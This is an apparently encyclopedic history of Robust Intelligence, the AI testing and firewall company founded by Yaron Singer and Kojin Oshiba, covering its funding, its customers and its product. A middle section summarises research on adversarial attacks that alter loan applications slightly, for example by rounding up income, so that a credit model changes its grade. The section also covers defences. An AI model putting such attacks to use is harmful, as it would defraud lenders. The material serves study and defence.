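# Yaron Singer and Robust Intelligence, 2019 to 2024

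## The founders, the company and the sources on it

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco company that sold software for testing artificial intelligence (AI) models and protecting them in use. Yaron Singer, a computer scientist at Harvard University, founded it in 2019 with his former student Kojin Oshiba, and the networking company Cisco bought it in 2024. An AI model is a program that has learned from data to make predictions or to produce text or images. Models make mistakes, sometimes because someone has deliberately fooled them. The company's software was meant to find such failures before a customer relied on a model, and to catch them afterwards.

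The main dates are these:

- Summer 2019: Singer starts the company, according to Calcalist's *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview that the Israeli business paper published in January 2022.
- 21 October 2020: the company goes public with its existence and with $14 million of funding, on the date that Startup Intros (2020), a funding database, gives. The sum combined seed money with a Series A, the first large round of venture funding after the seed.
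- December 2021: Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital lead a Series B, the next large round, worth $30 million, as reported in Calcalist's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021).
- 2023: the company turns to generative AI, a change that Warner, in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, traces to a client's phone call that January.
- August 2024: Cisco announces the purchase. Cisco (2024) reported on 24 September that it had completed the deal.

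Before 2023 the company's customers mostly used predictive AI, meaning models that output a score, a class or a forecast, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Generative AI produces text, images or code in answer to a prompt. A model of either kind is in production once it is in use and its outputs affect customers or decisions. Robust Intelligence's stress test was a set of automated checks on a model and its data before production. Its AI firewall was software around a model in production. *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, a page on the company's website, described a program that learns a particular model's weaknesses and "wraps around it to protect it from making mistakes". The firewall at first checked only a model's inputs, and later versions also checked its outputs. The company sold the stress test and firewall together as the Robust Intelligence Model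 Engine, or RIME.

### Singer's route from Berkeley to the company

Singer studied mathematics and computer science at Tel Aviv University and then completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011. His dissertation was on algorithmic mechanism design, the study of rules, such as those for an auction, that give people a reason to report private information truthfully and that a computer can carry out in reasonable time.

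Singer took a break from his doctorate to found a start-up, Bidwave. According to Warner, its system calculated how much to pay people for posting advertisements on social media. Calcalist describes it as a technology for identifying influencers. The two descriptions are compatible, since the value of a post to an advertiser depends on how many people its author reaches. Singer started the company partly because he wanted to try his algorithm on real data, which nobody would give to a graduate student. He worked on it for about a year, turned down a chance to sell it to Facebook, and returned to his degree.

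Bidwave's system kept producing wrong answers. Singer concluded that the problem came from feeding machine learning output into a decision-making algorithm, and he explained it to Warner using the example of Google Maps. A model first predicts how long each stretch of road will take, and an algorithm then searches for the route with the shortest total time. The algorithm works correctly, but it uses the predicted times as if they were true.

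Suppose the direct road takes 20 minutes and the ring road 23, but the model predicts 24 for the direct road and 22 for the ring road. The algorithm chooses the ring road, and the driver loses three minutes. Nothing in the output reveals the mistake, because 22 is less than 24. In route planning, the loss is limited. If the prediction for each stretch of road is off by at most *e* minutes and no route has more than *k* stretches, the chosen route can be at most 2*ke* minutes slower than the best one, because the predictions can underestimate the chosen route by up to *ke* and overestimate the best route by the same amount. With ten stretches and errors of up to half a minute, the limit is ten minutes. Other decisions may not have such a limit, and the harm that imperfect inputs do to algorithms became a large part of Singer's research.

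Warner and Calcalist differ on where Singer first noticed the problem. Calcalist reported in 2021 that he discovered it at Google, where he worked on algorithms to speed up model training and saw how easily incorrect or misleading data could cause a system to make errors. He may well have encountered the problem at both Google and Bidwave. Neither account gives details an outsider could check, such as what data Bidwave used or how far off its answers were, so the story is better evidence of how Singer came to explain his work than of what happened at Bidwave.

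Singer joined Google in 2011 for two years, on a machine-learning research team that then had four people. Harvard hired him in 2013. According to *Yaron Singer granted tenure*, from Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), he studied the power and limits of algorithms "whose input is learned from data" and learning methods that withstand adversarial noise, meaning errors that an opponent introduces deliberately.

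That second interest extends the Bidwave problem by adding an attacker. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2018) used a credit score to explain what an attacker could do. A model that sorts applicants places each of them on one side of a boundary. For an applicant near the boundary, a slight change to one figure, such as the ratio of debt to total credit, may flip the decision. An input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Models also fail without interference when the data they receive in use have drifted away from the data they were trained on. This is called distribution shift, and it will affect a model trained on summer travel times in the first week of snow. Robust Intelligence would sell protection against both adversarial examples and distribution shift.

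Harvard's announcement of Singer's tenure, a permanent professorship, indicates that he received it after founding the company. The usual account has him winning tenure first and then giving up its comfort for a start-up, and Calcalist dated his tenure to 2018. But Harvard's theory group still called him an assistant professor on 15 February that year, in *Yaron Singer named Sloan Research Fellow* (Theory of Computation at Harvard, 2018), and the Harvard SEAS news list dates the tenure announcement to 11 February 2020, some months after the company's founding. Because tenure cases take a long time, Singer may have had a good idea in 2019 of how his would end. Still, Harvard's dated notice is better evidence than an interview two years later.

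Singer ran the company while on leave from Harvard. Global Venturing, a trade publication, called the leave a sabbatical when the company launched in 2020, and Calcalist later called it unpaid. Sources also differ on when his professorship ended. Theory of Computation at Harvard's *Prof. Yaron Singer* lists him as faculty from 2013 to 2022, but also as "currently on leave". Duffy, in *‘Hyped Just About Right’*, a 2024 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, reported that he had left in July 2023 to focus on the company. The later date is more likely, since a professor on leave still holds the post.

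### Oshiba and the three assumptions

Oshiba entered Harvard in 2014 and first studied social philosophy. He told Weekly BCN (2023), a Japanese trade paper, that the economist Yusuke Narita had persuaded him that changing a society takes data more than theory. He switched to computer science and statistics and received his degree in those subjects in 2019. Before founding the company, he worked as a machine-learning engineer at QuantCo, a consulting firm, where he helped set up the Japanese branch.

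Oshiba met Singer in a graduate seminar, which he needed special permission to take as an undergraduate. Singer noticed him when Oshiba led a workshop on TensorFlow, an open-source machine learning library, and the two began to write papers together. Oshiba remembers that they worked as equals, and that Singer asked what he thought instead of handing him things to implement. At the end of a semester Singer invited him to co-found a company, and Oshiba told Warner that he said yes before asking for any details.

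They had not yet decided what the company would make. But Oshiba's own account in Weekly BCN makes his decision sound less sudden. He had planned on a career in research and changed course shortly before graduating, after many discussions with Singer convinced him that businesses would soon have to face the risks of AI and that somebody had to put the research into practice. So when he agreed, he probably knew that the company would deal with the risks of AI, if not what it would make.

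Oshiba explained the link between the research and the business by telling Warner that AI and machine learning are "glorified algorithms", so anyone who finds the limits of algorithms is finding the limits of AI. This is true to a point, but a bank cannot use a theorem about what algorithms can do with imperfect data to identify which of its models is about to fail, and the founders still had to build something that would identify those models.

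Singer and Oshiba set down three assumptions, which Warner calls axioms:

- AI would keep growing at an exponential pace.
- There was no responsible way to expand AI without also developing a way to secure it.
- The market for AI security would therefore grow to billions of dollars.

The expectation of growth had some support. In 2021 Calcalist cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that the AI industry would grow from $50 billion in 2020 to more than $110 billion in 2024, or about 22 percent a year. The forecast covered AI as a whole and had no figure for security. Growth in AI would not necessarily create a market for securing it, because businesses that ought to secure their models might not do so, or might use their own engineers instead of paying an outside firm. Singer told Calcalist in January 2022 that nobody else was selling AI firewalls. He took this as a sign of opportunity,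 but it could also have meant that there were few buyers. Warner's account of the assumptions also dates from after the sale to Cisco, when the founders had every reason to remember having been right.

### How many founders

Most accounts give the company two founders. Robust Intelligence's own page, Warner's profile, and Harvard Magazine's 2025 article *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* name only Singer and Oshiba. Calcalist's report on the Series B mentioned only Singer. Sequoia Capital, an investor, credits "academics at Harvard" in its company entry, *Robust Intelligence*, without saying how many.

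The earliest press coverage suggests a larger group of founders. Kenrick Cai's Forbes report on the 2020 launch, cited in Wikipedia's *Draft:Robust Intelligence*, had a headline that began "This Harvard Professor And His Students Have Raised $14 Million". Two company directories, Seedtable's *Yaron Singer* and Employbl's *Robust Intelligence*, list four founders: Singer, Oshiba, Eric Balkanski and Alexander Rilee.

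The evidence that Balkanski was a co-founder is good. He wrote his Harvard doctorate under Singer and is now a professor at Columbia University, and Columbia Engineering's *Eric Balkanski* lists him as "Co-founder, Robust Intelligence, 2019-2020". He became an assistant professor at Columbia in 2020, which would explain the short stay. The evidence for Rilee comes only from directories. Zonebourse's *Alexander Rilee*, an entry on a French financial site, calls him the company's founder and lists a Harvard degree and earlier work at the software firm Palantir. A career table on the site dates his time at Robust Intelligence from 2019 to 2021. The site also lists him at Palantir as both a senior vice president in engineering and a private equity investor, so its details deserve some caution. Directories also copy from one another, so matching entries may not be independent evidence.

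Most likely, four people started the company, two of them left within about two years, and later accounts named the two who had stayed. Most accounts leave out Balkanski and Rilee, but none denies that either was a founder.

### Who tells the story

Nearly everything public about Robust Intelligence comes from people with some stake in it. The company and Cisco wrote their announcements to win customers, so these are more useful for dates than for claims to have been first, and even the dates can be unreliable: a second Cisco page puts the purchase in October 2024, after the company had already reported it complete. Press interviews mostly repeat what Singer told a reporter, who wanted a good story and had little means of checking it. The author of the 2025 Harvard Magazine article had worked at Robust Intelligence in 2021 and 2022, and disclosed this at the end. Trade reports can be careless,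 as when RegTech Analyst's *Cisco enhances AI security capabilities with Robust Intelligence acquisition* (2024) wrongly dated the founding to 2021. Warner's profile is the fullest account and includes setbacks, but Sequoia, which had backed the company since 2019, published it after the sale, and venture funds use stories about past founders to attract new ones. Research papers are more reliable because, although their authors want credit, they have to set out their methods and other researchers can repeat the work. The papers don't show whether the product helped the customers who bought it. Public filings would be the best evidence on money, because false statements in them carry legal penalties. However, a private American company does not have to publish its accounts, and the notice it files when it sells shares privately covers the sum raised, not how well the software works. Directories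 also give funding figures, but these are unreliable. Seedtable's *Robust Intelligence* gives total funding of $30 million above a list of rounds that add up to $47 million, and it dates a seed round to March 2019, before the summer in which Singer says the company began. The shortage of independent material also affected Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors declined a draft article on the company in October 2024 because its references did not show that the subject qualified, and again in March 2025, when a reviewer objected to its promotional tone.

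## What research and demonstrations showed about failing models

Singer's research at Harvard included decisions where losses are not limited as they are for the driver in the route-planning example. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved that, for one widely used class of functions, data good enough for learning a function are not always good enough for finding the choice that maximizes it.

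### Learning a function and optimizing it

Suppose an advertiser can pay *k* of *n* people to post about a product, and wants as many people as possible to see the posts. Somebody who follows two of the chosen people counts only once. The number of people who see the posts is an example of a coverage function, in which each item covers a set of weighted points and the value of a selection is the total weight of the points that at least one selected item covers. The advertiser does not know the function, but has records of who posted in past campaigns and how many people saw the posts.

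Coverage functions are easy to learn. The number of records needed grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*. With that many records, a program can predict the reach of nearly all new campaigns of the same kind to within any percentage the advertiser chooses. Coverage functions are also fairly easy to maximize for anyone who can look up the value of any selection, because an efficient method can then find a selection worth at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the best one.

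Balkanski and colleagues proved that the records alone are still not enough to choose well. No algorithm that sees polynomially many samples can guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−Ω(√log *n*)) of the best value, where Ω hides a constant. This fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for large enough problems no such algorithm can guarantee even one percent of the best value. The theorem holds for samples from any distribution and for algorithms with unlimited computing time. It holds even if the algorithm knows which points each item covers and lacks only the weights. This is a worst-case result, meaning that every such algorithm does badly on some coverage function, though it may do well on others.

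The proof constructs functions for which the samples give no information about the best choice. It divides a small share of the items into groups of *k*, one of them good and the others bad, and uses the rest as a mask. A large sample contains so many masking items that they cover everything on their own, so its value is the same whichever group is good. A smaller sample contains very few items from any one group. With *k* close to *n*^(2/5) and samples of up to about *n*^(3/5) items, the average is *n*^(3/5) × *n*^(2/5) / *n*, or one item per group. The functions give a few good items exactly the same value as a few bad ones. The values differ only when many items from one group are selected together, because good items keep adding value while bad ones overlap. The best selection consists of all *k* good items, and no sample resembles it. The algorithm may work out the groups, but it has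 to guess which one is good.

A function can be learnable and still unsafe to optimize. A learned model counts as accurate if it is right about cases like those in its data, and a model that treats all the groups alike is right about almost every past campaign. An optimizer, however, searches every possible selection, including unusual ones that the data provide no information about.

The same paper also shows that samples are enough for a nearly optimal choice if each item adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is selected. When an item's contribution can shrink in the presence of other items, the guarantee depends on the curvature *c*, which measures how far it can shrink. The guaranteed share of the best value is about (1 − *c*)², or a quarter when *c* is one half. Singer made a stronger claim in *Eliminate AI failures*, an interview on the Practical AI podcast. He said he had studied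 whether good algorithmic decisions are possible with imperfect models, and that the answer was "mathematically no". That is true of some classes of problem. The theorem also involves no corrupted data, so software that inspects inputs would not help the advertiser. It gives a reason to distrust decisions based on learned models, but the case for a firewall needs other evidence.

### Small changes to loan applications

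The founders' experiment on loans comes much closer to the product. Sarkar, Oshiba, Giebisch and Singer (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, tested how little somebody has to change in a loan application to change the result. They used 421,095 applications submitted in 2015 to LendingClub, an online lender that grades each applicant from A to G. Interest was 5 to 8 percent on an A loan and 25 to 29 percent on a G loan, and moving by one grade could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points.

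The researchers had no access to LendingClub's model, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. The network used 44 numerical features, such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and six others, such as the applicant's state. It predicted the right grade for 94.46 percent of test cases.

They then attacked their network in several ways. The simplest method computes *x** = *x* + ε sign(∇*L*), where *x* is the application and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The sign of the gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which changing each figure makes the answer worse, and the attack moves every figure by the same small step ε in that direction. Other methods recalculate the direction after each step, or change only the figures that matter most. An average change of 1.3 percent per figure made the network misclassify 95 percent of the applications.

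A real applicant would find this harder, because the strongest attacks require the network's gradients, which a lender is unlikely to share, and can alter figures that applicants do not fill in themselves, such as a credit score. The 95 percent figure also counts every changed grade, including changes for the worse. In one illustration, changes of up to 4 percent in three inputs moved an applicant from A to B, which means a higher interest rate. The researchers therefore added a cruder attack that needs no gradients and changes just one or two figures by a fixed percentage. Changing only the ratio of loan to income worked quite well, and an applicant could do that by rounding up their income. This result is more worrying for a lender, although it comes from a stand-in model and not from LendingClub's.

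As a defence, Sarkar and colleagues retrained the network on altered applications. Their method starts with equal weights on six kinds of data, the original applications and five kinds of altered ones. After each round of training, it puts more weight on the kinds that the network handles worst. This produces a collection of networks, one from each round. Harvard Magazine wrote in 2018 that having several classifiers is attractive because an attacker cannot know which one the system is using at any moment.

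On the kind of data it handled worst, the defended system assigned the right grade 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a baseline that kept the weights equal. The method's mathematical guarantee means little at this scale. It includes an error term of √(2 log *m* / *T*), for *m* kinds of data and *T* rounds. With the experiment's six kinds and ten rounds, the term is about 0.6, which is most of the scale if losses run from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 360 rounds. The improvement is therefore an experimental result, not a guaranteed one, and the researchers measured it on attacks they had also trained against. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which also used Lending Club data, found that such training helped substantially when the test attack matched the kind in training, which suggests that this overlap matters.

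The company did not build its product on this defence. Singer told Practical AI that retraining an image classifier to resist attacks might cut its accuracy from 98 to 37 percent, and that no customer would accept this to guard against a tiny number of bad inputs. He called this a mathematical fact, though he was recalling the best result he knew of for one type of model. He proposed leaving the model alone and putting separate software in front of it, much as companies buy a firewall instead of asking every programmer to write one.

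### From stress test to firewall

RIME started with a stress test, which ran hundreds of small tests on a model and its data before release, according to Robust Intelligence's *Product Overview* (dozens, according to another version of the page). The customer supplied a reference dataset, which showed what normal data looked like, and an evaluation dataset to compare with it. RIME could check the data without the model or its predictions, but with access to the model it could also change inputs and watch the predictions.

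Robust Intelligence's *RIME v11 Release Note* grouped the tests into four categories: abnormal inputs, distribution shift, the model's behaviour on different slices of the data, and data cleanliness. Each test received a severity score that combined how common a problem was with how much it affected the model. The effect on the model matters because an abnormal input does not always lead to a wrong answer. In a sample run in Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests*, RIME inserted categories that the model had never seen, and accuracy stayed at 0.970.

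RIME then used the results to configure the firewall, writing a file of rules that gave each rule's columns, its estimated effect on performance and the action to take. In production, the firewall compared each input with the rules and let it pass, flagged it, blocked it or replaced a suspect value with a more likely one. According to Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall*, the default was to flag an input and block it only if it could cause an error in the software. A customer could also leave the firewall out of the live system and have RIME read stored predictions in batches, which the company called continuous testing.

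Singer's favourite example was an insurance model that uses a person's age to predict the chance of illness. Somebody enters the birth year, 1985, instead of the age, 36. Without a firewall, a model whose predicted risk rises steadily with age would return an absurd price, which an employee may notice. But many models for this kind of data sort people by thresholds, such as over or under 70, and would give the applicant the same high but believable price as the oldest customers.

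In the stress test, RIME would first learn the normal range of ages. Robust Intelligence's *Text Classification Tests* gives an example in which the limits are set at 0 and 97 because all ages fall in that range except 103 and 114, which occur once each. RIME would then put extreme ages into sample records and measure how much the predictions changed. If they changed a lot, age would get a rule with a high estimated impact. When 1985 arrived in production, the firewall would flag it as above 97. It could also correct the entry, and Singer suggested using the most common age in the data. But if that is 52, the customer gets the price for a 52-year-old. The rule doesn't detect that 1985 is a birth year, from which one could work out the right age. If the clerk had typed 63 for 36, the entry would have passed because 63 is within the limits.

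When it announced its Series B, Robust Intelligence said it had seen fraud models in customers' data that gave entirely different results depending on whether one text field had capitals. Nobody had tampered with the data, which came from several sources that wrote the same thing in different ways. To a model that treats each spelling as its own category, "USA" and "usa" may have no more in common than "USA" and "France". A format check handles this well because it can compare the entry with known spellings and restore the usual one. Robust Intelligence (2021) found a similar weakness in a language model that picks out names in text, where changes to capitals and spelling seemed to matter more than the surrounding words. The company did not name the fraud models or publish the tests, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

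Singer's third example, in Calcalist, was an airfare. If tickets normally cost between $100 and $2,000, a price in yen stands out because even the cheapest ticket would have cost over 10,000 yen at the exchange rate of the time. A range check can catch this error because the two currencies differ by a factor of about a hundred. It would miss a fare of 500 Canadian dollars in a column of US dollar fares, since 500 is within the normal range.

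### Accidents, shifts and attacks

The birth year, the capital letters and the yen are accidental errors, and a firewall is well suited to catching them because each is visible in a single input. Singer told Practical AI that the company did not care what had caused a failure so long as the model was protected, but he added that different causes required different algorithms.

Distribution shift may be invisible in any single input. If an insurer's customers grow older, every age is still a valid age, and only a comparison of whole batches reveals the change. Robust Intelligence's *RIME Tests* lists several measures for this, including the population stability index, which adds up (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*) over all categories, where *q* is a category's old share and *p* its new one. If the share of customers who fall ill rises from 10 to 30 percent, the index is 0.2 × ln 3 − 0.2 × ln(7/9),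 or about 0.27, which exceeds the lowest of RIME's default thresholds, 0.2. However, an insurer that predicts illness over the coming year has to wait a year for the true figures. Shifts in the inputs show up sooner, but they do not reveal whether the predictions have become worse.

Deliberate attacks are the hardest for such checks to catch, because an attacker can choose values that look normal, such as an income rounded up by 2 percent. RIME did test models for this weakness before release. By default, one test changed up to three features by at most 1 percent of their range, on a sample of ten rows. The test resembled the loan experiment and could warn a customer that a model was fragile. But the documentation lists a check on individual inputs only for outliers, capital letters and unseen categories, not for these small changes. A check for them would be difficult to write, since a slightly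 altered application looks just like an honest one from somebody with a slightly higher income. Attacks that leave traces are easier to detect, such as the invisible characters that RIME inserted when testing text models, which a check on permitted characters could find.

A range check can also miss a doctored photograph, because every pixel can have a permitted value. Will Knight's December 2020 article in Wired, *This Company Uses AI to Outwit Malicious AI*, covered the company's demonstrations with check scanning and face recognition. Demonstrations like these can show that a model can be fooled, but not how often criminals try it or how many attempts a firewall would stop.

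### The Zillow claim

Zillow, an American property company, used a model to help price the houses it bought and resold. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the business had lost about $304 million in the third quarter, after buying 9,680 homes and selling only 3,032. Singer told Calcalist that the models had learned from pre-pandemic data, and that the firewall could have detected the failure in advance because it checks whether a statistical distribution makes sense.

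Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave a different explanation, blaming "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices" in the statement from Zillow Group (2021). Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for months after buying it, and Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported that Barton told investors the company could not do this accurately enough for the business to be safe. The forecasts had missed in both directions. In its *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Zillow reported a margin of 5.76 percent on the homes in the second quarter and expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. Barton considered something close to Singer's diagnosis, that the company could blame an extraordinary event, adjust its models and carry on, but he rejected it as naïve because he expected more such surprises.

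Part of Singer's claim is plausible. Zillow described an unprecedented rise in house prices, which a comparison of old and new data would probably have detected. An earlier warning might have persuaded Zillow to buy fewer houses. But Zillow already knew about the pandemic, and an alarm about unusual data would not have shown whether prices would rise or fall next. Singer also said that the model had missed houses staying on the market longer during the pandemic, which fits poorly with Zillow's account because an unprecedented rise in prices normally goes with quick sales. He offered no test of RIME on Zillow's data. The firewall might have detected a change in the market, but whether it would have prevented the loss depends on what Zillow's managers would have done with the warning.

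### Missing measurements

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of what share of bad inputs RIME caught or how many good inputs it flagged by mistake. Both figures are needed to judge a firewall, because one that flagged every input would catch all the bad ones but also flag all the good ones.

False alarms matter especially when bad inputs are rare. On the Practical AI podcast, Singer spoke of 0.001 percent of inputs being bad, or 100 in ten million. By default, RIME's outlier test sets its limits so that no more than 1 percent of the values in a column fall outside them. If the firewall flagged 1 percent of the good inputs, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 100 bad inputs, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. RIME may have done far better, since the 1 percent is only a ceiling and customers could adjust the rules, but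 outsiders cannot tell without published figures.

The available figures come from the company itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021), Robust Intelligence said its approach could cut testing that sometimes takes months to a few hours. The article named no customer or task. Running hundreds of ready-made tests is surely faster than writing them one by one, but the time a customer saved would also depend on how long its staff spent working out which warnings mattered.

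## What the records say about funding and customers

Without published test results, the next best way to judge the product is by who was willing to pay for it. Robust Intelligence raised at least $44 million from investors, and by early 2022 it was naming several large companies as customers. The evidence on funding is fairly good up to that point, but it is much harder to tell how many customers it had, when they started paying and how much they spent.

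### Three rounds and a later total

Sequoia led Robust Intelligence's first two funding rounds. According to Calcalist, the company raised a $3 million seed round before the Covid-19 pandemic and an $11 million Series A in March 2020. The company announced both rounds in October 2020 as a combined $14 million, and Global Venturing named Engineering Capital and Harpoon Ventures as the other investors.

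The $30 million Series B followed in December 2021. Robust Intelligence said that Tiger Global led the round and all three existing investors took part. Calcalist reported that Tiger Global and Sequoia led it together, but the company was in a better position to know. SiliconANGLE reported that the company planned to spend most of the money on product development and the rest on sales. Robust Intelligence did not disclose a valuation, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the investors received.

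These rounds add up to $44 million, the same total Robust Intelligence (2022) gave in a post the following March. Press figures were slightly higher, probably because they were rounded up. Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m*, which mislabelled the Series B as a Series A, put the total at $45 million, and Calcalist's January 2022 interview put it at nearly $50 million.

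Two later biographies of Oshiba, Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba* and SVJP's *Kojin Oshiba*, give the funding as $60 million. Rounding does not explain the extra $16 million.

One possible explanation is double counting. Startup Intros gives a total of $58 million over four rounds. A Spanish government start-up directory lists rounds that add up to the same total ($3 million, $11 million, $14 million and $30 million), but the $14 million is the sum of the first two. The $47 million in rounds on Seedtable would result from counting only the seed money twice. Somebody could have rounded $58 million up to $60 million. But the two biographies share most of their wording, which suggests that Oshiba supplied the text, and he is unlikely to have needed a database to know how much his own company had raised.

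An unannounced round is more likely. Forge's *Robust Intelligence IPO date and status*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists three investors missing from the company's announcements: Cisco Investments (Cisco's venture arm), In-Q-Tel and Sherpalo Ventures. They were also missing when the company listed its backers in March 2022. If Forge is right, they probably invested between then and the sale to Cisco in 2024, and a round of about $16 million would close the gap. 2023 would make sense, since the company was then rebuilding its product for generative AI.

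A Form D, the official notice of a private share sale, could settle how much the company raised, but none of these accounts cites one. There may not be one, since a company can also sell shares privately under an exemption that doesn't require the notice. For now, the announced rounds support a total of $44 million. The $60 million figure is plausible and comes from a founder who had reason to know the total.

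### Sequoia's partner and JPMorgan Chase

The first investor was Bill Coughran, a partner at Sequoia who had been a vice president of engineering at Google. Singer met him in San Francisco around the end of 2019. Singer told Warner that Coughran "didn't need to be convinced" that AI would spread everywhere and was a vulnerable technology. Sequoia's entry for the company lists Coughran as the partner responsible.

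Coughran also helped the company find a customer. Late in 2019, Singer had prepared something between a sales pitch and a trial for JPMorgan Chase, and it exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive AI. An engineer at the bank concluded that it did not need such a product, and the bank turned Singer down. Coughran then introduced him to the bank's head of AI and quantum security, who thought the need would come sooner than most people expected. In February 2020 this executive told Singer that a programme would have a budget in six months. The pandemic began a month later, and the plan stalled.

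JPMorgan Chase eventually became a customer. Fast Company's *This company's software is designed to protect against AI disasters* reported that Robust Intelligence had won the bank, Deloitte and Hitachi as customers "last year". That was probably 2022, because the customer list Robust Intelligence published in March 2022 includes none of the three. If so, the sale took more than two years from the first pitch.

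A sale that comes through an investor's introduction is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a stranger, because the introduction can get a start-up a meeting it would not otherwise get. But the bank had already seen the case for the product made on its own models and had said no. It bought only after the company had software in use elsewhere, so it is unlikely that the bank was just doing Coughran a favour.

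### Selling a mock-up to Expedia

According to Warner's profile, the travel company Expedia became the first buyer of the AI firewall in September 2020. Robust Intelligence had found Expedia through an unsolicited LinkedIn message. Expedia's vice president of data science wanted the software for quality assurance, perhaps even more than for security. Many people in his organisation were excellent researchers with doctorates but lacked coding expertise, and he hoped the software would find problems in their models. Those models predicted, for example, whether a customer would book a hotel or flight at a certain price.

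The company did not yet have a product to sell. It had shown Expedia a realistic mock-up made in Figma, a software design program. Oshiba remembers thinking, "Shit, now we have to make this work." Expedia supplied some sample data, which was enough to test the technology but not to get it working at scale. The founders therefore hoped the contract negotiations would last long enough for their engineers to finish the firewall.

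Three months before the planned delivery, seven of the company's twelve employees left. According to Warner, they were discouraged because the company had won only one customer in a year and a half. Singer and Oshiba met to decide whether to continue or return the investors' money. The fact that they could consider returning it suggests that the company was not short of cash. It had raised $14 million, and twelve employees at $250,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year. The founders decided to continue, and the remaining five employees delivered the software on time.

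### Ten clients or one

Reports from late 2020 are hard to reconcile with Warner's account that the company still had only one customer after a year and a half. If the company started in the summer of 2019, that would be about the beginning of 2021. In October 2020, Global Venturing reported that the company had 15 staff, planned to double that number, and was working with 10 clients. In December, the press reported that PayPal, the Japanese technology services company NTT Data and a large ride-share company were using its technology. Singer would not say how they were using it, for fear of helping attackers.

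Much of the difference could be explained by what people meant by a client. A start-up can work with ten organisations that have let it test a model or agreed to a free trial, even if only one has agreed to pay. PayPal and NTT Data could have been using the technology in a test or free trial. That would also explain why employees who knew about PayPal still thought the company had only one customer.

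Some of the remaining discrepancies may arise because the sources describe different products. Warner calls Expedia the first sale of the firewall, but the company also had a stress test that customers could use without the firewall. However, according to the December press report, the company was selling both tools, while Warner writes that it had no product at all in September. Either the engineers made very quick progress in three months, or one of these descriptions is wrong. The staff numbers are easier to reconcile, since three people could have left between October and the mass departure, or the larger figure could have included the founders and interns.

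The 2020 reports were written at the time, but a company announcing itself has good reason to count its clients generously. A story about nearly failing with one customer was more attractive in 2024 than it would have been to a buyer in 2020. Warner's profile also wrongly describes Singer looking for his first customers during high interest rates and inflation. In 2020 the US Federal Reserve had cut rates almost to zero, and prices rose by little more than 1 percent. High rates and inflation came later, so the founders or Warner may have combined events from different years. The accounts of the mock-up and the departures are probably true, because founders rarely invent facts like these about themselves. The claim of only one customer is less certain and most likely means one customer with a contract.

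### Tens of millions of dollars in sales

A year later the company seemed to be doing much better. Calcalist reported in December 2021 that it had dozens of clients, including several Israeli financial and insurance companies, and Globes called them "dozens of paying customers". The company had about 50 people. Calcalist at first described all 50 as developers, but its January interview gave 50 as the total number of employees and mentioned a sales team.

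Singer told Calcalist that the company emailed businesses it had never met, showed them the failures in their systems, and had them as customers within three or four weeks. At that speed, it could have gone from one customer to dozens during 2021. But Warner describes sales that took months, for Expedia, and years, for JPMorgan Chase, although large companies may buy more slowly than others. Three or four weeks sounds more like the time needed to agree on a trial.

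The January interview also credits the company with "tens of millions of dollars in sales", which is doubtful. Even $20 million, the lowest reading, would mean an average of about $830,000 from each of 24 customers, or $400,000 from each of 50. But in January 2023, according to Warner, Singer considered a contract worth at least $1 million over several years to be one of his biggest yet. Average sales close to that size are unlikely for a company that had delivered its first firewall within the previous year or so. The figure may refer to the full value of multi-year contracts, or include deals the company expected to close. The phrase is the reporter's and not a quotation from Singer, so it could also be a misunderstanding.

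Globes went further, reporting that the company worked with dozens of Fortune 500 and Fortune 100 companies. The Fortune 500 ranks the largest companies in the United States, and the Fortune 100 is the top 100 of that list. If the company had only dozens of customers in total, nearly all of them would have had to be large American companies, leaving little room for the Israeli clients or for Tokio Marine, the Japanese insurer Globes gave as an example.

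The Series B is some evidence of growth, since investors usually look at a company's contracts before putting in $30 million. But they were also paying for future growth, and the round does not show what the contracts were worth.

### Which customers, and who named them

The company named no customers in its Series B announcement, only industries, from payments and travel to genomic diagnostics. Customer names appear in other accounts, and the longest list is from Boring Business Nerd, a directory of start-ups. This table gives the main lists by date.

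| Date | Customers named | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | PayPal, NTT Data, an unnamed ride-share company | Press interview with Singer |
| December 2021 | PayPal, Bosch | SiliconANGLE |
| December 2021 | PayPal, Expedia, Tokio Marine | Calcalist and Globes |
| March 2022 | PayPal, Expedia, Medtronic, NTT Data, Tokio Marine | Robust Intelligence |
| Probably early 2023 | JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte, Hitachi | Fast Company |
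| After the 2024 sale | Expedia, JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte, Intuit, US government | Warner |
| After the 2024 sale | JPMorgan Chase, IBM, Expedia, US Department of Defense | Gold House |
| After the 2024 sale | JPMorgan Chase, Apple, IBM, Intuit, US Department of Defense | SVJP |
| Undated | PayPal, Expedia, Deloitte, Equinix, US Department of Defense, Bosch, PwC, Rakuten, Compass | Boring Business Nerd |

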